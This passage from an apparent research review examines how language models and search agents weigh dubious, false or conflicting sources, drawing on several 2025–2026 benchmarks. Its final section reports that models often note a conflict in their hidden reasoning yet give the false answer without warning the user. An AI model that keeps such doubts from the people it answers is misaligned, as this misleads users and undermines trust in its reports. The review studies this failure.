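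Other models also tend to choose when they should abstain. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organization. Neither table had a source, so there was no basis for choosing between them. The models could pick either value or "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 gave the option to abstain a probability below 10% on average, and only one gave it more than half. These models answered without a chain of thought, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models. But it suggests that the tendency to choose is not specific to o3 or to the wording of the SMeL prompts.

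### Search results made to order

The SMeL Test hands a model its documents, so the model cannot look for a better source. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested search agents that could. Their software intercepts each search and has another model, Gemma-4-31B, write a single page of about 100 words in reply. Before each page, the software draws three properties at random, with probabilities that the researchers set:

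- **Trustworthiness** is whether the page looks credible, judging by its address and style.
- **Relevance** is whether the page addresses the search query.
- **Factuality** is whether its claims are true.

For a query about the composer Claude Debussy's use of the orchestra, one dubious-looking page began "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game" but gave a broadly accurate account. A false page, written in the sober style of an encyclopedia, described Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer. An irrelevant page described an ancient siege of Sparta. The addresses of dubious pages came from a published list of misleading websites. When people checked a sample of 50 pages, they agreed with the intended trustworthiness label 96.4% of the time and with the factuality label 85.5% of the time.

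Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time and kept the other two at 100%. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. The HotpotQA questions mostly require combining a few facts from Wikipedia, while those from BrowseComp-Plus concern obscure subjects and usually take many searches. Six systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The others were small open-weight search agents, including Search-R1 and DR-Tulu, both trained by rewarding good answers. Each system could search up to 100 times per question. The GPT-5 models received no warning that results might be unreliable.

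The table shows the results when every page looked credible and when every page looked dubious. The facts on the pages were supposed to be true in both cases. "No answer" includes abstaining, running out of searches and failing to produce an answer in the required format.

| System | Credible pages: correct / wrong / no answer | Dubious pages: correct / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 80.2% / 19.5% / 0.2% | 79.0% / 21.0% / 0.0% |
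| DR-Tulu | 59.8% / 28.4% / 11.8% | 40.9% / 20.5% / 38.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% / 15.0% / 14.0% | 62.0% / 15.5% / 22.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% / 3.8% / 33.0% | 33.0% / 4.0% / 62.9% |

Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly regardless of how many pages looked dubious, and it almost never abstained. Its accuracy was good only because the dubious-looking pages happened to be right. Clickbait headlines and the addresses of known fake-news sites apparently had no effect on its answers, so it would have had no protection if the same pages had been false.

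DR-Tulu's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 40.9%, mostly because the share of runs that ended without a properly marked answer rose from 10.8% to 34.6%. Its responses almost never mentioned a lack of reliable information, so the dubious pages seem to have disrupted its output more than they made it cautious.

The GPT-5 models did become more cautious. At low effort they abstained more often, and at high effort they mostly kept searching until they reached the limit. When the pages looked dubious, the GPT-5 models and DR-Tulu more often named a particular site in their queries or added words such as "official", as a person who distrusted a page might. But the simulator returned another dubious page for every such query, so looking for a better source could never succeed. On the real web, the models might have found a good source in some of the runs that ended without an answer.

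Even so, GPT-5-mini at low effort answered 77.5% of the questions when every page looked dubious. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because a model that can answer a HotpotQA question without searching can use a dubious page that contains the same answer.

The biggest gap in the design is that no scenario combined a dubious appearance with false claims. The two tend to go together on the web, which is why a page's appearance is worth checking. DeepStress can therefore show whether a system responds to a source cue, but not how many errors that response would prevent.

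The simulator also returns only one page per search, while a real search returns several that a model can compare. In ordinary use, the number of dubious pages retrieved also depends partly on the model. In *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of models answering information requests, GPT-5.4 retrieved the highest share of highly credible sources among three models, and Gemini 3.1 retrieved the lowest.

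### Irrelevant pages, false pages and stored knowledge

In DeepStress, 11 of the 12 systems gave more wrong answers when every page was false than when every page was irrelevant. DR-Tulu answered 59.1% of questions wrongly with false pages and 33.8% with irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small search agent, abstained on 38.0% of questions when the pages were irrelevant but only 15.2% when they were false. Search-R1 answered most questions wrongly in both cases (89.5% and 79.2%).

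An irrelevant page is easy to recognize, because a page about Sparta does not answer a question about a composer. Rejecting a page that gives a false answer requires a second source or prior knowledge. The systems could therefore often tell whether a page answered the question but not whether the answer was true. The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness.

The two question sets show how much prior knowledge helps. When every page was false, the 12 systems answered an average of 33.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 0.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. Since the pages supplied no true answers, the correct HotpotQA answers had to come mainly from stored knowledge. Rousseau and colleagues confirmed this by running the models without search. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but about 2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions.

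Comparing these scores gives a rough measure of how much the false pages overrode the models' existing knowledge. GPT-5-mini at medium effort fell from 65.5% without search to about 60% with false pages, so it kept most of its correct answers. Of the two smaller agents, Search-R1 lost about a third of its correct answers, falling from 32% to at most 21%, and SpiqaDR lost about half, falling from 21% to about 10%.

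GPT-5-mini's result looks far better than the override rates that Yang and colleagues found for confusable answers, but the falsehoods in DeepStress were much cruder. The generator had instructions to introduce "severe factual errors", and anyone who knows a little about Debussy would recognize the claim that he was a 17th-century composer as false.

The false DeepStress pages also did not have to agree with one another, so when half of the pages were false, a system could search several times and look for the answer that kept recurring. A system that believed whichever page it received would probably score about halfway between its results with all true and all false pages. GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 68.2%, compared with a halfway point of 55.8%, and Search-R1 scored 51.0%, compared with 45.4%. The halfway point is only a rough benchmark because many questions need more than one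 page, but these results suggest that GPT-5-mini benefited from comparing pages and that Search-R1 benefited less.

### Giving credit for caution

Accuracy alone makes a cautious system look bad in these tests, since a system that refuses to trust a dubious page loses the point whenever the page is right. Rousseau and colleagues therefore devised a reliability-aware score. They first multiply the shares of pages that were trustworthy, relevant and factual:

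ρ = *T* × *R* × *F*

A system then scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or badly formatted one, and 1 − ρ if it abstains or runs out of searches. Abstaining therefore scores 0 when all the evidence is good (ρ = 1) and 1 when all of it is bad (ρ = 0).

When every page looks dubious but is relevant and true, ρ = 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, so giving no answer earns full marks. GPT-5-mini at high effort was correct in 33.0% of runs, abstained in 0.2% and ran out of searches in 62.7%. Its score is

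0.330 + (0.002 + 0.627) × 1 = 0.96.

Search-R1 was correct in 79.0% of runs and never abstained or ran out, so its score is 0.79. When the pages are fully reliable, ρ is 1 and giving no answer scores 0. The order then reverses, with Search-R1 scoring 0.80 and GPT-5-mini 0.63.

Most of GPT-5-mini's score of 0.96 comes from runs in which it searched 100 times and gave the user no answer. That is safer than a confident falsehood, but much less useful than promptly saying that the sources look unreliable. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that running out of searches could get less credit. If those runs got half a point each, GPT-5-mini's score would drop to 0.65, below Search-R1's. A system that refused every question would score a perfect 1. The score separates cautious systems from reckless ones, but the ranking depends heavily on how much credit a missing answer gets, so the full breakdown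 of outcomes is more informative.

### Which sources newer models prefer

Search-R1's indifference to its sources is not typical of current models, some of which may give a source's name too much weight. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, choose products, hotels and academic papers from live search results. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, most preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

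In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time, counting only cases in which they chose exactly one of the two. When the sites were swapped, they chose it 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, they chose it 19% of the time. Labeling an item as coming from a preferred site made models choose it more often, even though its title and content stayed the same.

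The models were choosing between products and papers, not judging facts, and a shopper may have good reasons to prefer a familiar site. But the experiment shows that the source of a result affects a model's choice and can outweigh the result's content. Song and colleagues found that the preference arose partly because information was missing, and models filled the gaps with assumptions about the site.

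Some of these preferences are sensible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different source names to texts with the same meaning and asked models to choose between them. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision, so they took its expertise into account. They were worse at recognizing a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the service's handle on X. A model that relies on how a name looks could also be fooled by an impostor with a similar name.

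Schuster and colleagues also found a reasonable order of preference in most models, which favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts when two sources disagreed. All the sources were invented, so the models were responding to the type of source, not the reputation of a particular one.

However, repetition could overturn this preference. When two social media accounts each supplied a table with the same value, models favoured that value over a government agency's. They favoured it almost as much when one account's table appeared twice, which added no evidence. But when a single table named both accounts as its sources, models mostly favoured the government's value. Repeating the text mattered much more than the number of people behind it, so a claim from a poor source could gain weight in search results by being copied. A reasoning model might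 notice the duplication, since the models tested had no chance to reason before answering.

Models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a misleading source far more often when the prompt labeled the source 90% reliable than when the label was 20%, while GPT's and Qwen's behavior hardly changed.

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company had retained. One source disagreed with the rest. In some versions it only stated a number, and in others it described a plausible method and added valid or impossible statistics. One impossible version reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points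 wide from a sample of 2,400, when the interval should be about 4 points wide for an estimate near 50%.

They measured the source's influence by how far it pulled the model's estimate away from the others:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

A value of 0 means the model ignored the source, and 1 means it adopted the source's number. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. If the other sources averaged 82% and the dissenting one reported 49%, the model would estimate about 60% in either case. The difference was somewhat larger for GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.58 with valid statistics and 0.48 with impossible ones. Across all six models, impossible statistics increased the source's influence by about three quarters as much as valid ones did.

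The models did not accept everything that sounded technical. A source that used jargon from the wrong field had little more influence than one that gave no method at all. When the models reviewed the source with the impossible interval on its own, with instructions to look for statistical problems, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Yet they mostly did not reject that evidence when they were weighing several sources at once. GPT-5.4 was much worse at spotting the subtler errors in the marketing and public health examples, which it caught in 23% and 20% of cases, so part of its trust in those sources came from missing the errors.

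## Whether more reasoning makes a model more careful

Models that can spot an impossible statistic but don't look for one might do better if they reasoned for longer. Comparing two models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Experiments that turn one model's thinking mode on and off, or change its reasoning effort, are more useful. The results of these experiments conflict, partly because they give the model different information to check a false claim against.

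### Thinking mode on and off

Yang and colleagues gave two sizes of the Qwen3 model false search results with and without thinking mode.

| Model | Thinking mode | Correct without search | Adoption, confusable | Adoption, unrelated | Adoption, fictitious | Override, confusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 53.8% | 75.7% | 19.0% | 47.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 57.2% | 57.7% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
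| Qwen3-30B | Off | 42.3% | 81.9% | 19.7% | 47.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | On | 44.1% | 63.1% | 11.9% | 30.9% | 38.5% |

Thinking mode reduced adoption of every kind of false answer and roughly halved the smaller model's override rate. Better recall explains very little of this. Qwen3-235B's adoption rate fell by 18 points, but it would have fallen by less than one if the model had gained 3.4 points of knowledge and otherwise treated known and unknown questions as before. The comparison between modes is imperfect because each override rate covers only the questions the model knew in that mode, and thinking may also change when a model searches. But this is the best evidence that reasoning makes models more careful with search results. Even in thinking mode, both models adopted more than half of the confusable answers.

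The effect was less consistent with other tools. When a code executor returned wrong results, thinking mode cut the override rate from 34.0% to 17.0% for the larger model and from 52.2% to 37.0% for the smaller one. In another test, the models used a second model to summarise papers and novels, and the summaries contained a false claim. The override rate then rose slightly with thinking mode, from 21.4% to 22.7% and from 21.5% to 24.0%. Thinking may have helped only with the code executor because a model can redo a calculation in its chain of thought but can't check a summary against a paper it never received.

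Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Thinking in a Crowd*. They took 6,828 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a dataset of questions on science and language, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write six short passages for each: two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading. One question asks whether it is a paradox or an apostrophe to say that nobody goes to a restaurant anymore because it's too crowded. A misleading passage defines a paradox as "simply a statement that uses exaggeration for emphasis or effect". The models read one or two passages, with no source given, and answered the question without searching.

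| Passages supplied | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| First misleading passage | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Second misleading passage | 74.3% | 77.3% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Both misleading passages | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

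Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the damage done by misinformation. Accuracy fell further with thinking on, even as a share of the answers the models had originally got right. With the second misleading passage, Qwen lost about 20% of its correct answers with thinking on and 14% with it off. But thinking still gave the higher accuracy in every row except one, where Hunyuan did about a point worse. The main effect of the misleading passages was to remove most of the benefit of thinking. Thinking removed 72% of Qwen's errors when there were no passages, but only 12% with the second misleading passage.

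Most of the benefit remained when the models also had a helpful passage. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why. It examined multi-document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases, and had failed to pick out the most relevant document in another 27.7%. The analysis covers only cases where thinking helped, so it does not show how often thinking made answers worse.

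It is unclear why thinking protected models much better in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in this one. Their models were larger, which may be enough to explain the difference. The type of falsehood also differed. A model can compare the wrong answer in a false search result with the answer it remembers, but if it takes a false definition as a premise and reasons carefully from it, it will reach a false conclusion. The definitions were also given as background for the question, so using them was somewhat reasonable.

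Rousseau and colleagues kept the search agent DR-Tulu from reasoning by using software to close each reasoning block as soon as the agent opened it. Its accuracy barely changed. Averaged over runs in which every page was dubious, irrelevant or false, DR-Tulu answered 21% of questions correctly with reasoning and 20% without. With good pages, the figures were 59% and 55%.

Without reasoning, DR-Tulu did fail differently. When the pages were irrelevant, the original often ended without a properly marked answer, while the version without reasoning mostly gave wrong answers. Reasoning may therefore have prevented some wrong answers, but only because the model failed to mark an answer properly. However, the reliability-aware scores imply that the version without reasoning abstained or ran out of searches in about 24% of the bad-page runs, compared with 9% for the original. DR-Tulu was also trained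 to reason, so cutting off its reasoning puts it in a situation it never encountered in training.

A test of gullibility gives similarly mixed results. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked models whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, were truthful. An unbiased judge would call about 50% truthful. On average, three reasoning models judged 59.3% truthful, compared with 71.0% for three non-reasoning models from the same companies. OpenAI's o3 was much less trusting than GPT-4.1 (54.5% against 90.8%), but DeepSeek-R1 was more trusting than its non-reasoning counterpart V3 (78.7% against 55.3%). Models can check almost nothing in a hotel review, so the test is weak evidence of how they treat search results.

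### SealQA and the real web

Most of these experiments used text written to mislead, but *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used ordinary web pages. Six researchers spent eight months writing 254 questions for which search results conflict or contain no correct answer. One question asks for the latest award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the three also shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

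The full set is called Seal-Hard. Its hardest 111 questions form Seal-0, and five non-reasoning models failed each of these on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. This selection guarantees those models a score of zero on Seal-0, so their zeros can't show that reasoning helps. On a sample of 50 questions from Seal-Hard, five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged only 38.8%, while o3 scored 28.0%.

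Pham and colleagues gave some models ChatGPT's built-in search, which lets a model write its own queries and search again. For the others, software ran a Google search and pasted the results into the prompt. The table shows accuracy on Seal-Hard.

| Model | Type of search | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted | 4.3% | 11.4% |
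| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Pasted | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pasted | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| o3 | Built-in | not tested | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave half as many correct answers with search results as without them. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, where it had the least reason to revise its answers. On fast-changing facts, where search should help most, accuracy rose only from 6.2% to 7.8%. Accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024 and rose from 0% to 5.4% on those about 2025. This pattern is consistent with R1 replacing its stored answers with the search results regardless of which was more reliable.

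These figures measure accuracy, not adoption, and R1 declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models, so some of the loss may instead be caution. Some of it is due to the difficulty of the questions. When the prompt contained only pages that supported the right answer, R1 got 49.2% of questions right and GPT-4.1 got 48.0%. A few errors had nothing to do with search results. When asked which two countries share the longest continuous international border, GPT-5 reasoned that the answer was a stable fact, did not search, and named Canada and the United States. The benchmark's answer is Kazakhstan and Russia.

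The R1 figures also do not show that reasoning caused R1's score to drop. Pham and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3, and the other reasoning models in the table improved with pasted results. Those models had answered few questions correctly without the results, so their scores had little room to fall. With the results, R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-14B all scored about 11%, so R1 had mainly lost the lead that its greater knowledge had given it.

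Pham and colleagues also describe o3-mini as highly vulnerable to noisy results, but their figures for it are inconsistent. In the main results, its accuracy rises from 12.6% to 14.2% with pasted search results, but in a later comparison it falls from 14.6% to 12.2%. The breakdowns by question type add up to about 11.4% with search. R1's figures also vary, but the reason is clearer, because the 19.3% and 15.4% in the later comparison match the breakdowns for an updated version, R1-0528. The updated version still lost accuracy, though much less than the original.

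The type of search strongly affects accuracy, so R1's fall and GPT-5's rise do not show that newer models handle bad results better. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, with both types. Built-in search raised its accuracy from 15.0% to 20.5%, while pasted results lowered it slightly, to 14.6%. On facts that never change, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 64.6%, so search did not displace its knowledge as it did R1's. However, Pham and colleagues ran GPT-5 after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online.

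On Seal-0, GPT-5 with search scored 43.2%. Scores have since risen moderately. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* ranks Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first with 57.4%, and AnotherWrapper (2026) still ranked it first on August 20, 2026. Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0* lists scores from May 2026, including 56.2% for Argus-35B-A3B running as parallel agents, 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These sites collect results from different set-ups, and models released since then may do better.

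The set-up can matter as much as the model. In *EvoSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6% on Seal-0 when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same model scored 38.7% after the researchers' system wrote extra instructions for it, which included checking several sources before settling on an answer. The gain therefore came from how the model searched and checked.

### Low, medium and high effort

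Pham and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on Seal-0.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

More effort did not steadily improve scores, but the apparent declines are small. Of 111 questions, o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 correctly at low, medium and high effort, and o4-mini answered 7, 6 and 5. A score of 15% on a test this size has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so o3's drop from medium to high effort could easily be chance. GPT-5 scored best at high effort. The results support the claim that extra reasoning does not reliably remedy bad search results, but they are too weak to show that it does harm.

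DeepStress is more informative because it separates wrong answers from missing ones. The table gives GPT-5-mini's average results over runs in which all pages were dubious, irrelevant or false, and its accuracy when every page was good. The table also counts the tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and wrote, and adds 500 to that count for each search.

| GPT-5-mini's effort | Correct, bad pages | Cost per question, bad pages | Correct, good pages |
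|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 3,000 | 71% |
| Medium | 43% | 26,400 | 81% |
| High | 27% | 55,600 | 63% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy peaked at medium effort, as o3's did on Seal-0. It fell at high effort mainly because the model more often searched until it reached the limit and gave no answer, not because it accepted more false claims. When every page looked dubious, it gave wrong answers in 4.0% of runs at high effort, compared with 15.5% at low effort.

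This is some evidence that effort makes a model more careful, but much of that care was unrelated to the quality of the sources. Even when every page was good, GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in 32.0% of runs and was wrong in only 3.8%. It seems to have required more evidence before answering in general, and still more when pages looked dubious. With dubious-looking pages, about 11% of the answers it did give at high effort were wrong, compared with 20% at low effort.

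Without search, more reasoning effort often makes a model less careful. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions they had to answer from stored knowledge. Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy much, and it made several models answer when they should have abstained. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, instead abstained more.

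One reason for the difference may be that a search agent can spend extra effort on getting new evidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng consider facts that no general rule can predict, such as a particular person's birthday. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the information stored in the model and *Y* its final output. Reasoning only processes what is already in *M*, so

I(*A*; *Y*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With search results *S*, the limit becomes I(*A*; *M*, *S*), which is higher if the results add anything useful about the answer. Neither limit says how well a model uses what it has. A model may have learned in training that a certain site is unreliable, and reasoning could help it apply that knowledge.

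The same paper notes that turning thinking on can help even when more thinking does not. Yang and colleagues' gains from thinking mode are therefore compatible with results on Seal-0 staying flat as reasoning effort increased. A model may notice obvious conflicts with a short chain of thought and find little more with a longer one.

### Why the results differ

The most natural explanation for the gains is that a chain of thought lets a model assess its sources explicitly. It can write down what it remembers and evaluate whether that or the search result is more likely to be correct. This would explain why override rates fell with thinking mode, and why thinking helped when a helpful passage accompanied a misleading one. But these experiments changed the whole chain of thought at once. A more direct test would remove only the sentences that assess a source and check whether the answer changes.

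Pradhan and Goley examined two open-weight reasoning models, a Qwen model and OLMo 3.1 Think, and found reasons to doubt that more reasoning makes a model more careful. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. Before the reasoning began, probes could distinguish legitimate from specious methods even on a subject they had not seen in training. They scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the reasoning, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.71. Probes for impossible statistics stayed near chance throughout, so reasoning had apparently not produced a general signal that the numbers were wrong. However, a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

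Pham and colleagues conjecture that the failures occur because longer chains of thought amplify irrelevant or false material. Two of them read 100 responses from several models and found that o3 sometimes overthought a question and rejected a valid answer, while R1 often went back and forth without reaching a clear conclusion. *Thinking in a Crowd* similarly claims that thinking leads models to rationalise false premises. Responses were longer when the passages were misleading, but the errors the paper sorted by cause came from questions without passages, so they cannot show how a false passage caused errors in the reasoning.

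The closest evidence for amplification comes from the tests without search. In one gpt-oss-20b trace, Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that "maybe in 2005" turned into "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented details as support. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared an average of 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. A false search result could start the same process, but none of these experiments tested that. In DeepStress, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers at high effort than at low effort, which is evidence against a general version of the theory.

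Training could explain both the gains and the failures, since a reward for correct final answers encourages checking only if checking makes those answers more accurate. Suppose that 98% of the pages a model sees in training are sound. A model that accepts every page is right 98% of the time. Another model checks each page. It catches half of the false ones and then finds the right answer, but it also rejects 1% of the sound ones and gets those questions wrong. This model is right 98.02% of the time, so training would barely favour it. If only 70% of the pages were sound, checking would raise accuracy from 70% to 84.3%.

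Rousseau and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, attributing the brittleness of agents such as Search-R1 to narrow rewards and the greater caution of the GPT-5 models to broader training. Their comparison can't establish this, because the open-weight agents had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and differed from the GPT-5 models in many other ways.

Yang and colleagues changed the training environment directly, using GRPO to reward three open-weight models for correct answers whether the search results were true or false. This should have helped a good deal if the only problem were that training had contained too few false pages. Adoption of false answers fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B, but rose by 2.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B. They also used DPO to train the models on pairs of responses to the same false result, teaching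 them to prefer the response that resisted it. This lowered adoption for all three, but by at most 4.7 points, and each model became slightly less accurate when the results were true. The training runs were small and used synthetic search results, so larger runs might do better.

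## What reasoning traces show that answers leave out

When a model repeats a false search result, it may have missed the problem, or it may have detected something wrong and used the result anyway. The first failure requires better detection, and the second requires the model to act on what it detects or at least tell the user. The final answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers use reasoning traces to tell them apart.

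### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues studied runs in which six models gave the confusable false answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the German chancellor. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to label only the reasoning attached to the final answer, without showing it the answer itself. It marked a conflict if the reasoning called a result wrong, suspicious or inconsistent with something else, and separately marked any mention of the correct answer. The two Qwen models, both in thinking mode, return their full traces. The GPT and Gemini models return only summaries, and in many runs they returned nothing.

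| Model | Runs that gave the false answer | With readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 731 | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 670 | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 821 | 445 | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 639 | 418 | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 519 | 43 | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 387 | 116 | 18.1% | 19.0% |

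In the 2,423 runs with readable reasoning, the models mentioned a conflict 913 times but warned the user only once. Most of these mentions came from the Qwen models, which noted a conflict in 762 of their 1,401 runs. If they had told the user about every conflict they wrote down, more than half of their false answers would have included a warning.

The Qwen percentages are probably a little too high. Three people labelled 403 traces from the two models, and their majority label matched GPT-5.6-Luna's 87.8% of the time. In most disagreements, GPT-5.6-Luna marked a conflict and the people did not. Adjusting for this would lower the two rates to roughly 43% and 51%, although the labelled sample also included runs in which the model had not given the false answer.

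In at least half of the runs where a Qwen model mentioned a conflict, it did not mention the correct answer. The model may have treated the search result as doubtful without having a better answer, but it could still have abstained or warned the user.

The GPT and Gemini figures are much harder to interpret. Only 43 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 519 runs had summaries, and its 62.8% is 27 of those 43. If summaries are more likely to appear when a model has reasoned at length, the runs with summaries may contain more doubts than usual. The low GPT figures could mean that the models noticed fewer problems, or that their summaries left the doubts out.

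The 14 models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated something false, counting every kind of false answer and both web search and the code executor. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of its false search answers. Without it, the overall rate was 1.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only other model to reach about 10%. Muse adopted confusable answers about as often as the average model, so warning users more often did not make it better at rejecting those answers.

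The models were told to end with a short answer on its own line, but they could write anything before it, including a warning about the search results. A warning had to say something was wrong with the results, so a phrase like "according to the search results" did not count.

Thinking mode may even have hidden some doubts. In a separate count covering all three kinds of false answer, another grading model found 28 warnings in 3,272 false answers from the Qwen models with thinking mode off, and none in 2,446 with it on. One possible explanation is that a model without a separate trace has to do any reasoning in its visible answer, where the user can read its doubts. But warnings were very rare even with thinking mode off.

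The gap between reasoning and answer was even wider with the code executor. In runs where Qwen3-30B answered with the executor's wrong number, it had mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 87.9% of the time and the correct number 73.0% of the time. Some of those conflicts were about formatting or rounding. Unlike the search prompt, the code executor prompt also included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, which Qwen may have taken to mean that it should report whatever the tool returned.

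### How often doubt fails to change the answer

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model had expressed doubt when it gave the false answer. Judging whether doubt helps requires knowing how often a model gives the false answer after expressing doubt, so these figures do not show that doubt is useless.

Let *a* be the adoption rate, *d* the share of adopting runs with a doubt in the reasoning, and *e* the share of resisting runs with one. The probability of adopting the false answer after a doubt is then

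*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

For Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, *a* is 0.577 and *d* is 0.593. The paper does not give *e*, which cannot exceed 1. If *e* were 1, meaning the model expressed doubt every time it resisted, it would still have given the false answer in about 45% of the runs in which it expressed doubt. Correcting for GPT-5.6-Luna's errors lowers this minimum to about 41%.

Doubt could still be useful. If *e* were 0.9, the model would have given the false answer in 47% of runs with a doubt and 85% of runs without one. If *e* equaled *d*, doubt would have made no difference. Yang and colleagues' published figures are consistent with both cases.

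Some models that failed after doubting a result may also have acted reasonably. Yang and colleagues found that models often made more tool calls when results were false than when they were true, and nearly every model did so with the code executor. But in the search experiment, every further search returned the same false answer, which gave models some reason to drop their doubts.

The extra calls are useful evidence because they do not depend on a readable trace. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment and *DRNoise*, by contrast, false documents did not make models search noticeably more. The models could not have learned the answers in those two studies from training, and a model may be more likely to search again when a result contradicts something it already knows.

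### A warning that fades

Ahdritz and Kleiman give an example of a doubt disappearing within a single trace. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise what was known about an invented government agency from a Wikipedia-style page, a piece of fan fiction and some irrelevant pages. Only the fan fiction mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

Gemini began well, describing fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source" while planning its summary. It planned to give priority to the Wikipedia-style page and use the fan fiction page cautiously, perhaps to illustrate activities such as grants "if corroborated elsewhere", but no other page corroborated the grants.

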